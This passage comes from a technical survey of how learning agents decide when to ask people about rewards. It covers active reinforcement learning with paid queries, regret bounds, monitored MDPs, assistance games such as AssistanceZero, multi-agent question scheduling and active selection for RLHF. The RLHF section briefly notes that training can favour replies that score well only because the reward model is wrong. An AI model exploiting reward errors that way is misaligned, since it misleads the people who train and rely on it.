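*Active reinforcement learning*, which Krueger and colleagues defined, puts the decision to ask inside the task itself. Their simplest version is a multi-armed bandit with K arms and n rounds, in which the average reward of each arm stays the same. The agent collects the reward of every arm it pulls, but sees it only if it pays c. It can ask only about the arm it has just pulled. Its regret is

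Regret = E[ Σ (μ* − Rₜ + c × Qₜ) ], summed over rounds t = 1 to n

Here μ* is the average reward of the best arm, Rₜ is the reward in round t, and Qₜ is 1 if the agent pays to see that reward and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew the best arm would always pull it, never pay, and have zero expected regret.

If the cost c of observing a reward is zero, this is an ordinary bandit problem. If c is much larger than the differences between arms, a bad pull matters little compared with the cost of an observation, so the agent should identify a good arm in as few observations as possible. If c is higher still, the agent does best to rely on its prior and never observe a reward.

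The best agent pays to observe rewards at first, then stops permanently. Suppose a familiar arm always gives 0.5, and a new arm always gives either 0.6 or 0.3, with equal probability. One observation shows which. If the new arm is better, the agent gains 0.1 in each remaining round, so the observation is worth an average of 0.05 per remaining round. That is about 50 with 1,000 rounds to go, and 1 with 20 to go. Waiting teaches the agent nothing and leaves fewer rounds in which to use the answer, so if the observation isn't worth its cost c now, it won't be later.

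Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026), in *The Price of Knowledge*, extend this result to observation costs that differ from arm to arm. They prove that an agent loses nothing by requesting all its labels in an initial exploration phase.

The argument holds only if rewards stay the same. If the person's tastes change, an old answer loses its value, and an agent that has permanently stopped asking questions will never detect the change.

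### Why the usual exploration rules never ask

An ordinary bandit agent also has to try arms that may do badly, and researchers have simple, effective rules for choosing when to try them. Krueger and colleagues, and later Schulze and Evans, explain why these rules fail when each observation has a cost.

One such rule is optimism. The agent assumes that every uncertain arm is as good as it could plausibly be and acts accordingly. In an ordinary bandit, this leads it to pull arms it knows little about, and the rewards it sees correct its estimates. When observing a reward costs c, optimism fails because the agent plans as if it already knew every arm's average reward, so observing would gain it nothing. It therefore pulls the uncertain arm without looking and learns nothing. Thompson sampling fails for the same reason. The agent draws one possible world at random from its belief and acts as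 if that world were the true one, so it again has no reason to observe rewards.

An agent that learns the value of each action by trial and error does no better. Pulling an arm and observing the reward always yields c less than pulling the same arm without observing it, so the agent soon learns to stop observing, however valuable the information would have been.

*Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives an example on a grid with a small coin nearby and a large coin further away. The agent sees what coins are worth only after pushing a button that turns on monitoring, and it receives a penalty while monitoring is on. An optimistic agent collects the small coin every time, because it thinks that coin could be worth as much as the large one and can reach it in fewer steps. Even if every empty square carries a visible penalty that grows with the distance to the large coin, as a hint, the agent still takes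 the small coin because doing so ends the penalties sooner.

Exact planning would avoid all of this, but it quickly becomes impractical here too. Even if each reward is either 0 or 1, the number of beliefs grows as n²ᴷ for K arms and n rounds. That is about 1.6 billion for two arms and 200 rounds, and 10⁴⁸ for six arms and 10,000 rounds.

### The mind-changing cost heuristic

Krueger and colleagues propose a shortcut that looks several questions ahead without planning them all. The agent estimates how many observations in a row it would need before it might change its mind about which arm is best. It then compares their total cost with what it stands to lose by settling now. It pays for the next observation if and only if

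c × m < α × L

L is the expected regret of committing to the current favourite for all remaining rounds, and α is a setting that the designer tunes. The estimate of m is

m = 2 × [(T + 1) × Δ]², rounded up

where T is the number of times the agent has observed a rival arm and Δ is the estimated gap between that arm and the favourite. The agent uses the rival with the smallest result, and m is never less than 1.

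Suppose the closest rival has been 0.2 behind over 9 observations. Then m = 2 × (10 × 0.2)² = 8. If c is 2, changing the agent's mind would cost about 16. With L = 40 and α = 1, the agent keeps asking. If the rival is still 0.2 behind after 19 observations, m rises to 32 and the cost to 64, so the agent commits.

The researchers tested the heuristic over 10,000 rounds. In one test, the best of six arms gave a reward 70% of the time, the second-best 50%, and the other four 40%. Choosing the second-best arm in every round would lose 2,000 points on average. That equals the cost of 1,000 observations at c = 2, but only 40 at c = 50, the highest cost they tried on bandits.

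Rules that ignored the cost of a question, c, sometimes did badly as c changed. One of them asked in round t with probability 1/t, and another asked until a standard bandit algorithm had settled on a single arm. The mind-changing heuristic never quite beat the best rule at any particular cost, but it performed more reliably across costs. It also did slightly better than an agent with a stopping time fixed in advance, and it was less sensitive to the choice of α than that agent was to the choice of stopping time.

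### Rewards on every path

In a full Markov decision process, some states lie on every path. Krueger and colleagues give the example of the opening position in chess, which occurs exactly once in every game. Its reward, like the cherry's in the food-collecting example, cancels out of every comparison between policies, so the agent should never ask about it, however uncertain that reward is.

Schulze and Evans illustrate this with two small mazes. In *Late Fork*, the agent walks along a corridor and makes its only choice at the end, so it should ask only there. In *Early Fork*, it chooses between two corridors at the start. Every reward along the way helps determine which corridor is better, so every one is worth asking about.

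Deciding when to ask is more complicated when the agent moves between states, because it sees where its actions lead without asking and incurs a query cost only to see rewards. It can therefore explore the maze first and ask about rewards later, once it knows which states it can avoid. In a bandit there is nothing to explore without asking, so the agent has no reason to wait.

Krueger and colleagues tested a rule that sets a separate number of observations for each state and action:

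N(s, a) = k × (episodes left) × (value of knowing the reward) / c

An episode is one run through the task, k sets how readily the agent asks, and c is the reward it gives up for each observation. If knowing a reward is worth 0.02 per episode, 4,096 episodes remain and k is 1, the agent makes about 82 observations at c = 1 and 8 at c = 10. Knowing the reward of an unavoidable state is worth nothing, so the agent never asks about it.

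In a ten-state maze where only two states were worth asking about, this rule beat methods that set a single number of observations for all states. In a ten-state chain with a reward only at the end, it earned more reward but asked so many questions that it did worse overall. An agent that never asked did remarkably well in the chain at the higher query cost. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the task and an optimistic prior, and they warn against treating the results as a rigorous comparison.

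### Searching through possible futures

Schulze and Evans plan over beliefs, as Boutilier does, but by simulation. The agent's belief about the reward changes only when it accepts a penalty to observe the reward. They start from an existing search method, BAMCP, which draws a possible world from the belief, simulates a future in it, and repeats this many thousands of times. It gradually builds a tree of the most promising sequences. Beyond the edge of the tree, a fast learning program chooses the actions.

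With unlimited simulations, BAMCP would find the best plan. In practice it hardly ever asked, which Schulze and Evans attribute to a circular dependency. The quick program learns only from rewards that the agent has asked to see. The agent asks only if asking leads to more reward in its simulations. That happens only if the quick program uses the information, which an untrained program doesn't do.

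BAMCP++ changes BAMCP in two ways. The quick program now also learns from rewards within a simulation, so a simulated question can improve the simulated actions after it. The method also averages several simulations before deciding which branch of the tree to extend, so one unlucky simulation is less likely to make the method rule out asking.

On a bandit with two arms that gave a reward 20% and 80% of the time, with c = 0.5, BAMCP did little better than random choice. With more than 15 rounds, BAMCP++ came close to an agent that knew the best arm but lost c for each of three observations. With fewer rounds, it still did poorly. At 12 rounds, the best plan begins with a question, but asking is worthwhile only if the agent makes almost no mistakes afterwards. Most simulated futures contain mistakes, so the method underestimates the value of asking. At 15 rounds, it still underestimated the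 value of the first question after 100,000 simulations.

Schulze and Evans compared BAMCP++ with two simpler methods. One asks for the reward on the first N visits to each state-action pair. The other is a version of the mind-changing heuristic, which they had to tune separately for each task because it otherwise asked far too often.

| Task | BAMCP++ | Mind-changing heuristic | First N visits |
|---|---|---|---|
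| 25 random environments | 60.2 | 48.5 | 55.7 |
| Late Fork, length 4, 30 episodes | 28.2 | 25.1 | 26.1 |
| Late Fork, length 4, 50 episodes | 45.2 | 41.7 | 46.3 |
| Early Fork, length 5, 30 episodes | 23.8 | 22.8 | 23.7 |
| Early Fork, length 5, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 39.3 | 42.9 |

The figures are average total reward after subtracting the cost of questions. BAMCP++ led on the random environments and the shorter mazes, but fell behind as the number of episodes grew. The last task involves 250 decisions, and BAMCP++ had the same number of simulations per decision as in the easier tasks. Simple rules benefit from a long run because the agent has more time to benefit from questions it asked indiscriminately. The test also suited the first-N rule, since all the rewards were about equally noisy and one value of N could work for all of them.

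Tucker and colleagues point out in their supplementary material that BAMCP++ needs far more computation than their own bandit algorithms and that Schulze and Evans tested it on bandits of at most 40 rounds.

### How fast regret grows

In the worst case, when the arms are as hard to tell apart as possible, a good agent's regret over n rounds grows as n^(1/2) if observing rewards is free. If the agent has to pay to observe them, its regret grows as n^(2/3), and no algorithm can do better. Krueger and colleagues attribute the difference to the cost of distinguishing two nearly equal arms.

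Suppose the arms differ by Δ per round. The agent needs about 1/Δ² observations to tell which is better. If it never finds out, it may lose Δ in every round, or Δn over n rounds.

When rewards are free to observe, each pull of the worse arm loses only Δ. Finding out which arm is better takes about 1/Δ² pulls, so it loses about Δ × 1/Δ² = 1/Δ. Not finding out loses about Δn. The worst case is the gap at which these losses are equal. Setting 1/Δ = Δn gives Δ = n^(−1/2) and a regret of about n^(1/2).

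With paid rewards, every observation costs c, however close the arms are. If two arms' mean rewards differ by Δ, finding out which is better takes about 1/Δ² observations and so costs about c/Δ². Playing the worse arm for all n rounds loses Δn. These two amounts are equal when Δ = (c/n)^(1/3), which gives a regret of about c^(1/3) × n^(2/3).

Ignoring constant factors, regret over a million rounds is about 1,000 when observing rewards is free and 10,000 when c = 1. At c = 1, the agent pays for about 10,000 observations. If c rises to 8, it pays for only about 2,500, and its regret doubles to 20,000. Regret rises less than the price does because the agent responds by asking less and accepting slightly worse choices.

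Tucker and colleagues proved the lower bound of c^(1/3) × n^(2/3). They also showed that a non-adaptive algorithm, which decides in advance when to query, can match it. Adaptive algorithms can do better when the arms are easier to tell apart than in the worst case.

In *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations*, Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini (2025) looked for algorithms that do well in both easy and hard cases. In their setting, the best arm depends on a context, such as which user is visiting a website, and the agent may pay to see the feedback for any set of arms, including ones it didn't pull. The agent should soon be confident enough to pay only rarely if the rewards follow a fixed pattern (the easy case), but it has to keep paying if they change arbitrarily over time (the hard case). *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning* (2024) had already given an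 algorithm that handles both cases when there are no contexts.

Baudry and colleagues present two algorithms whose regret over n rounds grows roughly as n^(2/3) when rewards change arbitrarily, and far more slowly when rewards are stable. In the stable case, the first algorithm's regret bound grows in proportion to log n, but it also includes a factor of one over the square of the rarest context's probability. If the rarest type of user makes up 1% of visits, that factor is 10,000. The second algorithm avoids this factor, but its bound grows as the cube of log n. For a million rounds, log n is about 14 and its cube is about 2,600. Both guarantees hold only if the agent knows exactly how often each context occurs, but on a real website it could only estimate these frequencies.

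### How many questions are enough

Other results count questions without pricing them. *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* considers an agent that first explores its environment without any reward. It then asks a person whether particular actions in particular states are good or bad. The number of questions it needs is at most on the order of

H × d² / margin²

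up to logarithmic factors. H is the number of steps in the task, and d measures how complicated the person's judgement may be. The margin is the least amount by which the person's accuracy exceeds one half. Someone who is right at least 80% of the time on every question has a margin of 0.3. For someone who is right 60% of the time the margin is 0.1, and the bound is nine times as large.

The bound doesn't depend on how good the final policy has to be. An agent that must come within 0.1% of the best possible reward needs no more answers than one that must come within 10%, though it needs more exploration. Standard algorithms must observe a number of rewards that grows as the inverse square of the permitted error.

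This is possible because every reward in the paper is either 0 or 1. Once the agent's estimate of how often the person would say "good" is within the margin of the truth, the agent can round it to the correct reward and needs no more answers. The margin also rules out cases in which the person could hardly say whether an action is good. Such near-ties made the bandit agent's regret grow as n^(2/3), so the two results don't conflict. A robot whose routes differ slightly in comfort has many near-ties, so this bound wouldn't keep it from asking its users many questions.

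In the paper's simulations, the agent needed about 70 questions to come within 0.02 of the best policy, compared with about 200 when it didn't choose its questions actively. With the number of questions fixed, the average error fell from 0.05 to 0.005 as the margin rose from 0.02 to 0.1. At a margin of 0.05, about 150 questions and 2,000 steps in the environment reduced the error to 0.01.

### Rewards the agent can't pay to see

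Active reinforcement learning assumes that the agent can see any reward if it accepts a query cost. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) study a more general model in which some rewards may be impossible to see. A *monitor* with its own states and actions determines which rewards the agent sees. To see a reward, the agent may have to press a button, carry a special item, or work in an area with sensors. If a human supervisor goes home, the agent sees no rewards until she returns, but the task is the same and the unseen rewards still count.

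Some rewards may never become visible, for example because nobody supervises the night shift. In that case, Kazemipour and colleagues aim for the policy that would be best if every such reward were as low as possible. In their illustration, an agent can go up to a pile of gold bars, right to a snake, or left to either a snake or a treasure chest, but it can never see what happens on the left. Under this policy, the agent goes to the gold. If the treasure was on the left, the agent has missed it and could not have found that out by exploring.

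Their algorithm starts from optimism, adding a bonus to each uncertain reward that shrinks as observations accumulate. If a reward can never be observed, the bonus never shrinks, and the agent would keep returning to it forever. The algorithm therefore assigns the lowest possible value to any reward it hasn't yet observed. That alone would discourage the agent from seeking out rewards that are merely hard to observe, so the algorithm regularly switches to a separate exploration plan whose purpose is to observe rewards it hasn't seen. This makes observation a goal in itself, so the agent asks about rewards even when ordinary optimism wouldn't lead it to.

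Kazemipour and colleagues prove a bound on how much experience the algorithm needs, the first such bound for this problem. It holds even when some rewards stay hidden. In more than four dozen test environments, the algorithm learned faster than the method from *Beyond Optimism*, and faster still when it knew in advance how the monitor worked. The proof covers environments with finitely many states, in which the agent has to observe each reward separately. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) examines function approximation, which lets an agent estimate a reward it can't see from similar rewards it can see.

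## Asking and acting in one policy

Most of the agents described so far ask all their questions before acting on the answers. In active reinforcement learning, the agent mixes asking and acting, but it can ask only about the reward it has just collected, and the person does nothing except answer. A more general design gives the agent one policy that chooses at each step whether to ask a question or work on the task. The agent also learns from what the person does in the meantime.

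### A glass of wine

Suppose a host hires a robot to clear the table after one dinner party. There is a one-in-four chance that a guest leaves a half-full glass of wine. Half of all hosts want such a glass emptied, and the rest want it left alone. A wrong choice loses 4 points, so guessing loses 2 on average. Asking a question loses 1 point, and hosts always answer correctly.

A robot that has to ask before the party doesn't know whether there will be a glass. The answer saves 2 points a quarter of the time, or 0.5 on average. Asking loses 1 point, so the robot does better not to ask. A robot that can ask after seeing the table gains 2 − 1 = 1 point whenever there is a glass. If 20 such situations might arise, each with the same probability, the second robot asks five questions and gains 5 points on average. The first would lose 10 points on average by asking about all 20, so it still asks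 nothing.

Suppose the host is busy and takes five minutes to answer, and the robot loses 0.1 points for every minute it stands idle. It also has ten minutes of plate stacking to do, a job every host wants done. If it asks first and stacks plates while it waits, it loses no points to the delay.

The robot could also stack the plates first and watch the host. Suppose there is a 40% chance that during those ten minutes she empties another half-full glass or puts it aside, so the robot learns what she wants. If she does neither, the robot asks when the plates are done and stands idle for five minutes.

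| Plan | Average gain per party, compared with guessing |
|---|---|
| Ask before the party | −0.5 |
| Ask on seeing a glass, then stand idle until the answer comes | 0.125 |
| Ask on seeing a glass, and stack plates until the answer comes | 0.25 |
| Stack the plates first, and ask only if the host hasn't shown what she wants | 0.275 |

Which of the last two plans is better depends on how long the host takes to answer. If she takes eight minutes, the gain from watching first falls to 0.23, and the robot should ask at once.

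Stacking plates is useful whatever the host wants, and the robot can undo it, while neither is true of emptying a glass. In Turner's version of the problem, the person announces the reward later, and until then the agent does whatever works best on average across the plausible goals. He gives the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because of a badly written reward, where correcting the reward afterwards doesn't repair the equipment.

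### What the combined policy requires

An agent with one policy could always follow the questions-first plan, so in theory it can't do worse, but it has much more to plan. An agent that asks everything first only has to keep track of its belief until the questions are over. The combined policy needs a decision for every pairing of a belief with a state of the world, so a robot that distinguishes 100 beliefs and 1,000 arrangements of the table needs 100,000 decisions. People may also prefer to answer all the questions in one sitting and not be interrupted later.

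The agent also relies more on its response model, which now has to predict what the person does as well as what she answers. Suppose the robot believes that 80% of hosts who want glasses emptied would empty one themselves within ten minutes, and that all other hosts would do nothing. If the host does nothing, the robot lowers the probability that she wants the glass emptied from 50% to 17%. Leaving the glass then has an expected loss of 0.67 points, less than the cost of a question, so the robot leaves it without asking. But if she was at the door saying goodbye, her inaction carried no information, so the true expected loss is 2 points, and a robot that ignored her behaviour would have asked.

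### Assistance games

The standard formal model of this situation is the assistance game. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) introduced it in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* as the "hidden-goal" Markov decision process. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues followed in 2016 with "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". In the version that Laidlaw and colleagues use, the game has

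- a set of states, and a set of actions for each of the two players, the person and the assistant
- a set of possible reward parameters θ, and a probability distribution from which the game draws θ and the first state
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state after both players have acted
- a reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which both players receive and which depends on the state, the person's action aᴴ and the assistant's action aᴿ
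- a discount factor γ

Only the person sees θ. Her policy, πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ), gives the probability of each of her actions. The assistant's policy depends on everything both players have done so far. The two policies together earn

J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ], summed over steps t

Fixing the person's policy turns the game into the kind of POMDP described earlier, with θ hidden. The assistant observes the person's actions and updates its belief by Bayes' rule, using her whole policy in place of the response model. A question is one more action the assistant can take. It subtracts c from the reward and leaves the table as it was, but it puts the person in a state where her next action is an answer. The assistant asks whenever asking leads to a higher expected total reward than any other action, so there is no need for a separate rule for when to ask.

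In the worst case, choosing the assistant's best action is as hard as solving a general POMDP, even though the hidden goal is fixed. Fern and colleagues proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete even when every action has a fully predictable result.

Fixing the person's policy also prevents the game from capturing how the person and the robot adapt to each other. A host who knows the robot is watching might empty a glass in front of it to teach it what she wants. This works only if she expects the robot to understand and the robot expects her to teach.

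### Agents that learned to ask

Training both sides together is one way to produce such a convention. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained pairs of neural networks to collect objects on a small grid. Only one network, the principal, observed which of two kinds of object was wanted. The other network was the assistant. Both gained 1 point for each object of the right kind and lost 1 for each wrong one. They could communicate only by moving, and each game lasted ten steps.

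The assistants learned to watch the principal. On a 5 × 5 grid, a pair scored 4.6 on average, compared with 4.0 for a principal trained to work alone and 4.9 for a pair in which both could see the target. When each move by the principal carried a penalty of 0.4, the pair scored 3.6 and the principal alone scored 1.2. The assistant then did nearly all the collecting, and could even infer the target when the principal stayed still. When each network could see only one square around itself, the assistant followed the principal until a move revealed the target, then collected on its own.

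In another test, the assistant asked questions that nobody had programmed. The researchers showed it the target in half the games, so the principal couldn't tell whether the assistant needed help. When the assistant didn't know the target, it asked by moving into the principal's view. The principal then went to look at the object, and took one step closer only if the object was worth collecting.

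Ten people then took the principal's place, each playing 20 games with an assistant and 20 alone. They scored 4.2 with the assistant and 3.8 without it, a statistically significant improvement but less than the 4.6 that the assistants had reached with their trained partners. The gap came from the 12% of games in which a misunderstanding led the assistant to pursue the wrong kind of object throughout. Without those games, people did as well as the trained partners. Each pair of networks had developed habits, such as always making the same first move, that the people had no reason to share. Woodward and colleagues suggest training each assistant with many different partners.

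### Asking at the critical moment

A robot can also calculate when to ask. The method in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* begins by training on many versions of a task. For each version it learns a function Q(s, a, θ), the total reward from taking action a in state s and acting perfectly for θ from then on. While working for a person, the robot keeps a belief over θ and considers asking her to choose between two possible next actions. It computes the value of information as before, with Q(s, a, θ) in place of G(π, θ) and the best next action in place of the best policy. It asks only if that value exceeds the threshold c, which acts as the cost of asking. (The formula printed in the paper takes the maximum inside the average over θ, which would make every question worth zero, but the surrounding text describes this version.)

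Suppose the robot has to walk down a corridor and then turn left or right. The person wants one of the two turns, both equally likely, and the correct turn earns 10 points. In the corridor, walking on leads to 10 points under either θ, provided that the robot turns correctly later, so a question there has no value. At the fork, each turn is worth 5 points on average, so a reliable answer adds 5 points, and the robot asks.

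This calculation contains two opposite errors. It is too optimistic because Q is computed as if the robot will know θ from the next step on. In the corridor, the robot expects 10 points, although without an answer it would average 5. The calculation is also too pessimistic because it leaves out the value of later questions. In this example the errors nearly cancel, because the robot will ask at the fork and end up with 10 − c. The paper suggests that this often happens, since a question will be worth asking where the possible goals call for different actions. It reports good results in practice but no proof.

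Twenty-two people tried the method in a driving simulator. In a typical case, the car was stuck behind a slower one, couldn't move left, and asked whether to brake or overtake on the right. Drivers would differ in their answers. The study compared the method with asking at random times and with asking whenever the car was very uncertain how well its best action would turn out.

| When the car asked | Questions | Repeated questions | Difference from preferred speed | "Asked at the important decision points" (1 to 7) |
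|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the question was valuable enough | 8.2 | 0 | 7.9% | 5.3 |
| When it was uncertain | 10.3 | 8.5 | 14.7% | 4.0 |
| At random | 8.8 | 1.0 | 11.3% | 4.2 |

Most of the uncertain car's questions repeated the one it had just asked, probably because the answers didn't reduce the uncertainty that triggered the questions, as with the expert in the jail square. Participants rated the new method significantly higher than random asking on all five survey statements, but significantly higher than the uncertain car only on the one in the table. The researchers had told participants to express consistent preferences. The new method also worked on a real robot arm that pushed a cup to a marked spot, though a program answered the questions in that test.

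The robot asks when it reaches the fork, so it needs the answer immediately. This works for a robot that can stop and wait, but not for a car in city traffic. The paper proposes predicting several steps ahead which questions will become valuable, to give people more time to answer.

### An assistant that builds houses

Until recently, researchers had solved only assistance games with a handful of possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The person has a house in mind, and the assistant has to help build it without seeing the plan. Each player can move around an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, place nine kinds of block, and break blocks. Every block that brings the building closer to the plan earns 1 point, and every block that takes it further away loses 1. The assistant needs almost no knowledge of the plan to dig the foundation,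 but a great deal to add the final decorations.

The assistant cannot ask questions in words, but placing a block works much like asking one, because the person either leaves the block or breaks it, and both responses are evidence about θ.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It learned early on that placing and breaking blocks usually loses points, and ended up doing almost nothing. Even with several improvements, it built only about 7% of the house. They think it failed because it had to learn both what the person wants and how to help at the same time, from a very noisy reward.

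AssistanceZero separates the two. It adapts AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero's search requires a known result for each move, but here the result depends on what the person does next, and the reward depends on the hidden plan. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict four things from the history of the game: good actions for the assistant, the reward still to come, the person's next action, and the probability of each kind of block at each position in the finished house. The block probabilities are the assistant's belief about θ. The search uses the network's predictions to simulate what might happen after each action.

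Training takes so many games that it needs a simulated person. Of the eight compared, those that only maximised reward built much faster than real players and predicted their actions poorly. Others imitated recordings of five real players, which made them better predictors, but their small errors accumulated and they built too slowly. The best simulated person for training combined imitation with planning. After ten minutes it had completed 75% of a house, compared with 80% for real players and 41% for imitation alone.

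They then compared AssistanceZero with assistants trained more like today's language models. One learned to predict people's actions, and another had additional training on recordings of an expert helper.

| Assistant | Actions the simulated person took | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict people's actions | 240 | 2.3% |
| Same, plus training on an expert helper | 241 | 2.9% |
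| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the assistant trained on the expert's recordings and 4.0 for a human expert. They particularly liked how it responded to corrections. When it had built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

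These results show that an assistant can act well while uncertain which of an enormous number of goals a person has. The setting was favourable in one respect, because the five players whose recordings trained the simulated people saw the finished house as a transparent blueprint and so knew exactly what they wanted. Laidlaw and colleagues also sketch how the method could train a language model, with chat messages as actions, but they haven't tested this.

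### Guarantees when the game repeats

AssistanceZero has no proven performance guarantees. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves guarantees for a simpler game that a person and an assistant repeat for T rounds. In each round, the person sees a new θ and acts. The assistant sees her action but not θ, and responds. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1. The assistant cannot ask explicit questions, so the person's action has to both earn reward and reveal what she wants, and the best action for one purpose may be poor for the other.

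The natural benchmark is the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight, but finding it is hard. With ten possible values of θ and five actions for each player, there are already about 30 billion pairs. The researchers therefore measure regret against a fraction of that benchmark:

regret = (1 − 1/e) × (total reward of the best pair) − (total reward earned)

The fraction is about 0.63. The same number appeared earlier for choice questions built one option at a time, because both problems have diminishing returns and efficient methods can guarantee this fraction for such problems. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction for this problem, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

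Over T rounds, regret in their first method grows as T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. In their second method, the players agree in advance how sequences of the person's actions translate into policies for the assistant, and regret grows only as T^(1/2). Ignoring constants, the average regret after a million rounds is about 0.03 points per round for the first method and 0.001 for the second. But if the best pair would earn 0.9 per round, both methods guarantee only about 0.57 per round in the long run.

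The proof requires the person to follow an algorithm too. She has to work out a good policy for both players from all her past preferences, follow her part of it, and change it rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. The assistant can use any of a broad class of standard learning algorithms. Real people won't follow their algorithm, so the result is better understood as a limit on what two cooperative learners can achieve than as a guarantee for users. The proof also assumes that the person's preferences don't depend on what happened in earlier rounds.

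### Many agents, one person

Language-model agents add another complication, because one person may now supervise several of them. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) consider a manager whose agents each handle a different purchase. Each agent lacks one piece of information, such as the latest acceptable delivery date, which may be in the records of earlier orders or known only to the manager.

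In each period, an agent can search the records for missing information or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send the manager a question, which stays open while the agent carries on. If a search finds the information before the manager answers, the agent withdraws the question. The manager is available in only some periods and answers at most one question in each. Delays, searches, questions and answers all have costs, and the aim is to finish every task at the lowest total cost.

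Failed searches make further searching less attractive. If the information is in the records with probability p, and a single search finds it there with probability f, then after k failures the next search succeeds with probability

p × f × (1 − f)ᵏ / [1 − p + p × (1 − f)ᵏ]

With p = 0.6 and f = 0.5, the chance that the next search succeeds falls from 30% to 21% after one failure and 14% after two. An agent with nothing else to do should search until it has failed a certain number of times, then ask. In one example with these probabilities, it asks at once if the penalty for interrupting the manager is 1.5 or less, and after three failures if the penalty is 8.

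Wang and colleagues show that putting off a question can be a mistake even when the agent has other work to do. In their example, sending a question, answering it and each period of delay cost 1 each, while a search costs 0.1. The manager is available half the time. There is a 50% chance that the information is in the records, and a single search settles whether it is. The average costs are as follows.

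| The agent's other work | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period's worth | 3.60 | 3.55 |

If an agent has work to do, searching delays that work by a period, whereas the manager can answer while the agent works. Having work to do therefore raises the probability that the manager has to answer from 50% to 75%, even though the agent behaves optimally with or without work. So a low number of questions is weak evidence that an agent is using someone's time well. In this example, the work changes the agent's first move only if p is between 0.42 and 0.525. But when agents could search repeatedly, an extra period of work increased the expected number of answers in at least 88% of the settings examined.

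With several agents, someone has to decide which question the manager answers first. No simple ranking that sets each question's priority from its own task alone is always optimal. Suppose the manager is always available, and each search settles whether the information is in the records.

| Task | Cost of each period of delay | Chance that the records hold the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
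| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0 |

Whether the manager should answer A or B first depends on whether C is also waiting. If only A and B are waiting, she should start with A, the urgent one, for a total cost of 6.10 instead of 6.135. If C is waiting too, she should start with B, for a total of 7.36 instead of 7.65. While she answers B, A's agent will probably find its own answer, which leaves her free for C. If she answers A first, B and C will almost certainly both still need her.

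Finding the best plan for many tasks takes too much computation, so Wang and colleagues build an estimate from small problems. They compute the lowest possible cost Vᵢ of each task if it had a manager to itself, and the lowest cost Vᵢⱼ of each pair of tasks that share one. The estimated total is

Σ Vᵢ + Σ (Vᵢⱼ − Vᵢ − Vⱼ), with the second sum over all pairs

Each term in the second sum is the extra delay cost that arises because a pair of tasks shares the manager. If two tasks have no option but to wait for her, their delays cost 4 and 1 per period, and she is available half the time, the less urgent one waits two extra periods on average, so the term is 2. In every period, the *pairwise coordination policy* chooses the plan with the lowest sum of immediate cost and estimated future cost. It is optimal when at most two tasks still lack information, and its cost is at most twice the optimum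 once no search can succeed.

On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the policy's cost was on average 0.07% above the optimum, and 1.87% above it in the worst case. Its average cost was 18% lower than with always asking about the most urgent task, 29% lower than with searching once before asking, and 31% lower than with asking in random order. Most of that gain comes from planning each task well on its own, since a policy that did so but ignored the other tasks was only 1.24% above the optimum. Accounting for the demands on the manager's attention matters more when she has many agents. With 48 tasks, the full policy's cost was 12% lower than that of the simpler policy.

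The researchers also had language-model agents carry out purchasing tasks, with a program acting as the manager. The pairwise policy had the lowest average cost in all four settings, though it tied with two other policies in one. It saved 11% over the simpler policy when the manager was rarely available and searches were expensive. With ten sets of tasks per setting, that figure varied widely, but it was close to the 9% the model had predicted.

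All these results assume that the manager's answers and the agents' successful searches are correct. The policy also needs to know how often the manager is available. When it underestimated this by 0.2, it did slightly worse on average than the policy that ignored the other tasks, and in one case its cost was 10% above the optimum. Real managers may also answer several questions in one session, which the model doesn't allow. Nor does it let agents act on a guess. Wang and colleagues suggest adding that option, along with the risk of redoing the work if the guess is wrong.

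## Choosing which comparisons people label when language models are trained

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is a common way to use people's comparisons to train a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot. As Liu and colleagues describe it, developers first train the model to imitate good replies written by people. People then compare two of the model's replies to the same *prompt*, or request, and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward model to these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model towards replies with a high predicted reward, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Without the penalty, training could favour replies that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them.

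Suppose a developer has 10,000 prompts, and the model writes 16 replies to each. Each prompt allows 120 pairs, which makes 1.2 million possible comparisons, but the developer can afford only 10,000 labels. Most developers choose prompts at random. A developer using active selection instead tries to choose the comparisons that would improve the model most. These have to be chosen in large batches, because many people label at the same time and retraining a large model after every answer would take too long. The developer therefore can't use the answers to some comparisons in a batch to choose others in the same batch.

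### One round of selection

Most methods repeat a round like this until the budget runs out:

1. The current language model writes two or more replies to each of a sample of prompts.
2. The reward model predicts which reply in each pair people would prefer, along with how uncertain that prediction is.
3. A scoring rule ranks the pairs.
4. The developer picks a batch of high-scoring pairs, ideally ones that differ from each other.
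5. People label the batch.
6. The developer updates the reward model, the language model or both.

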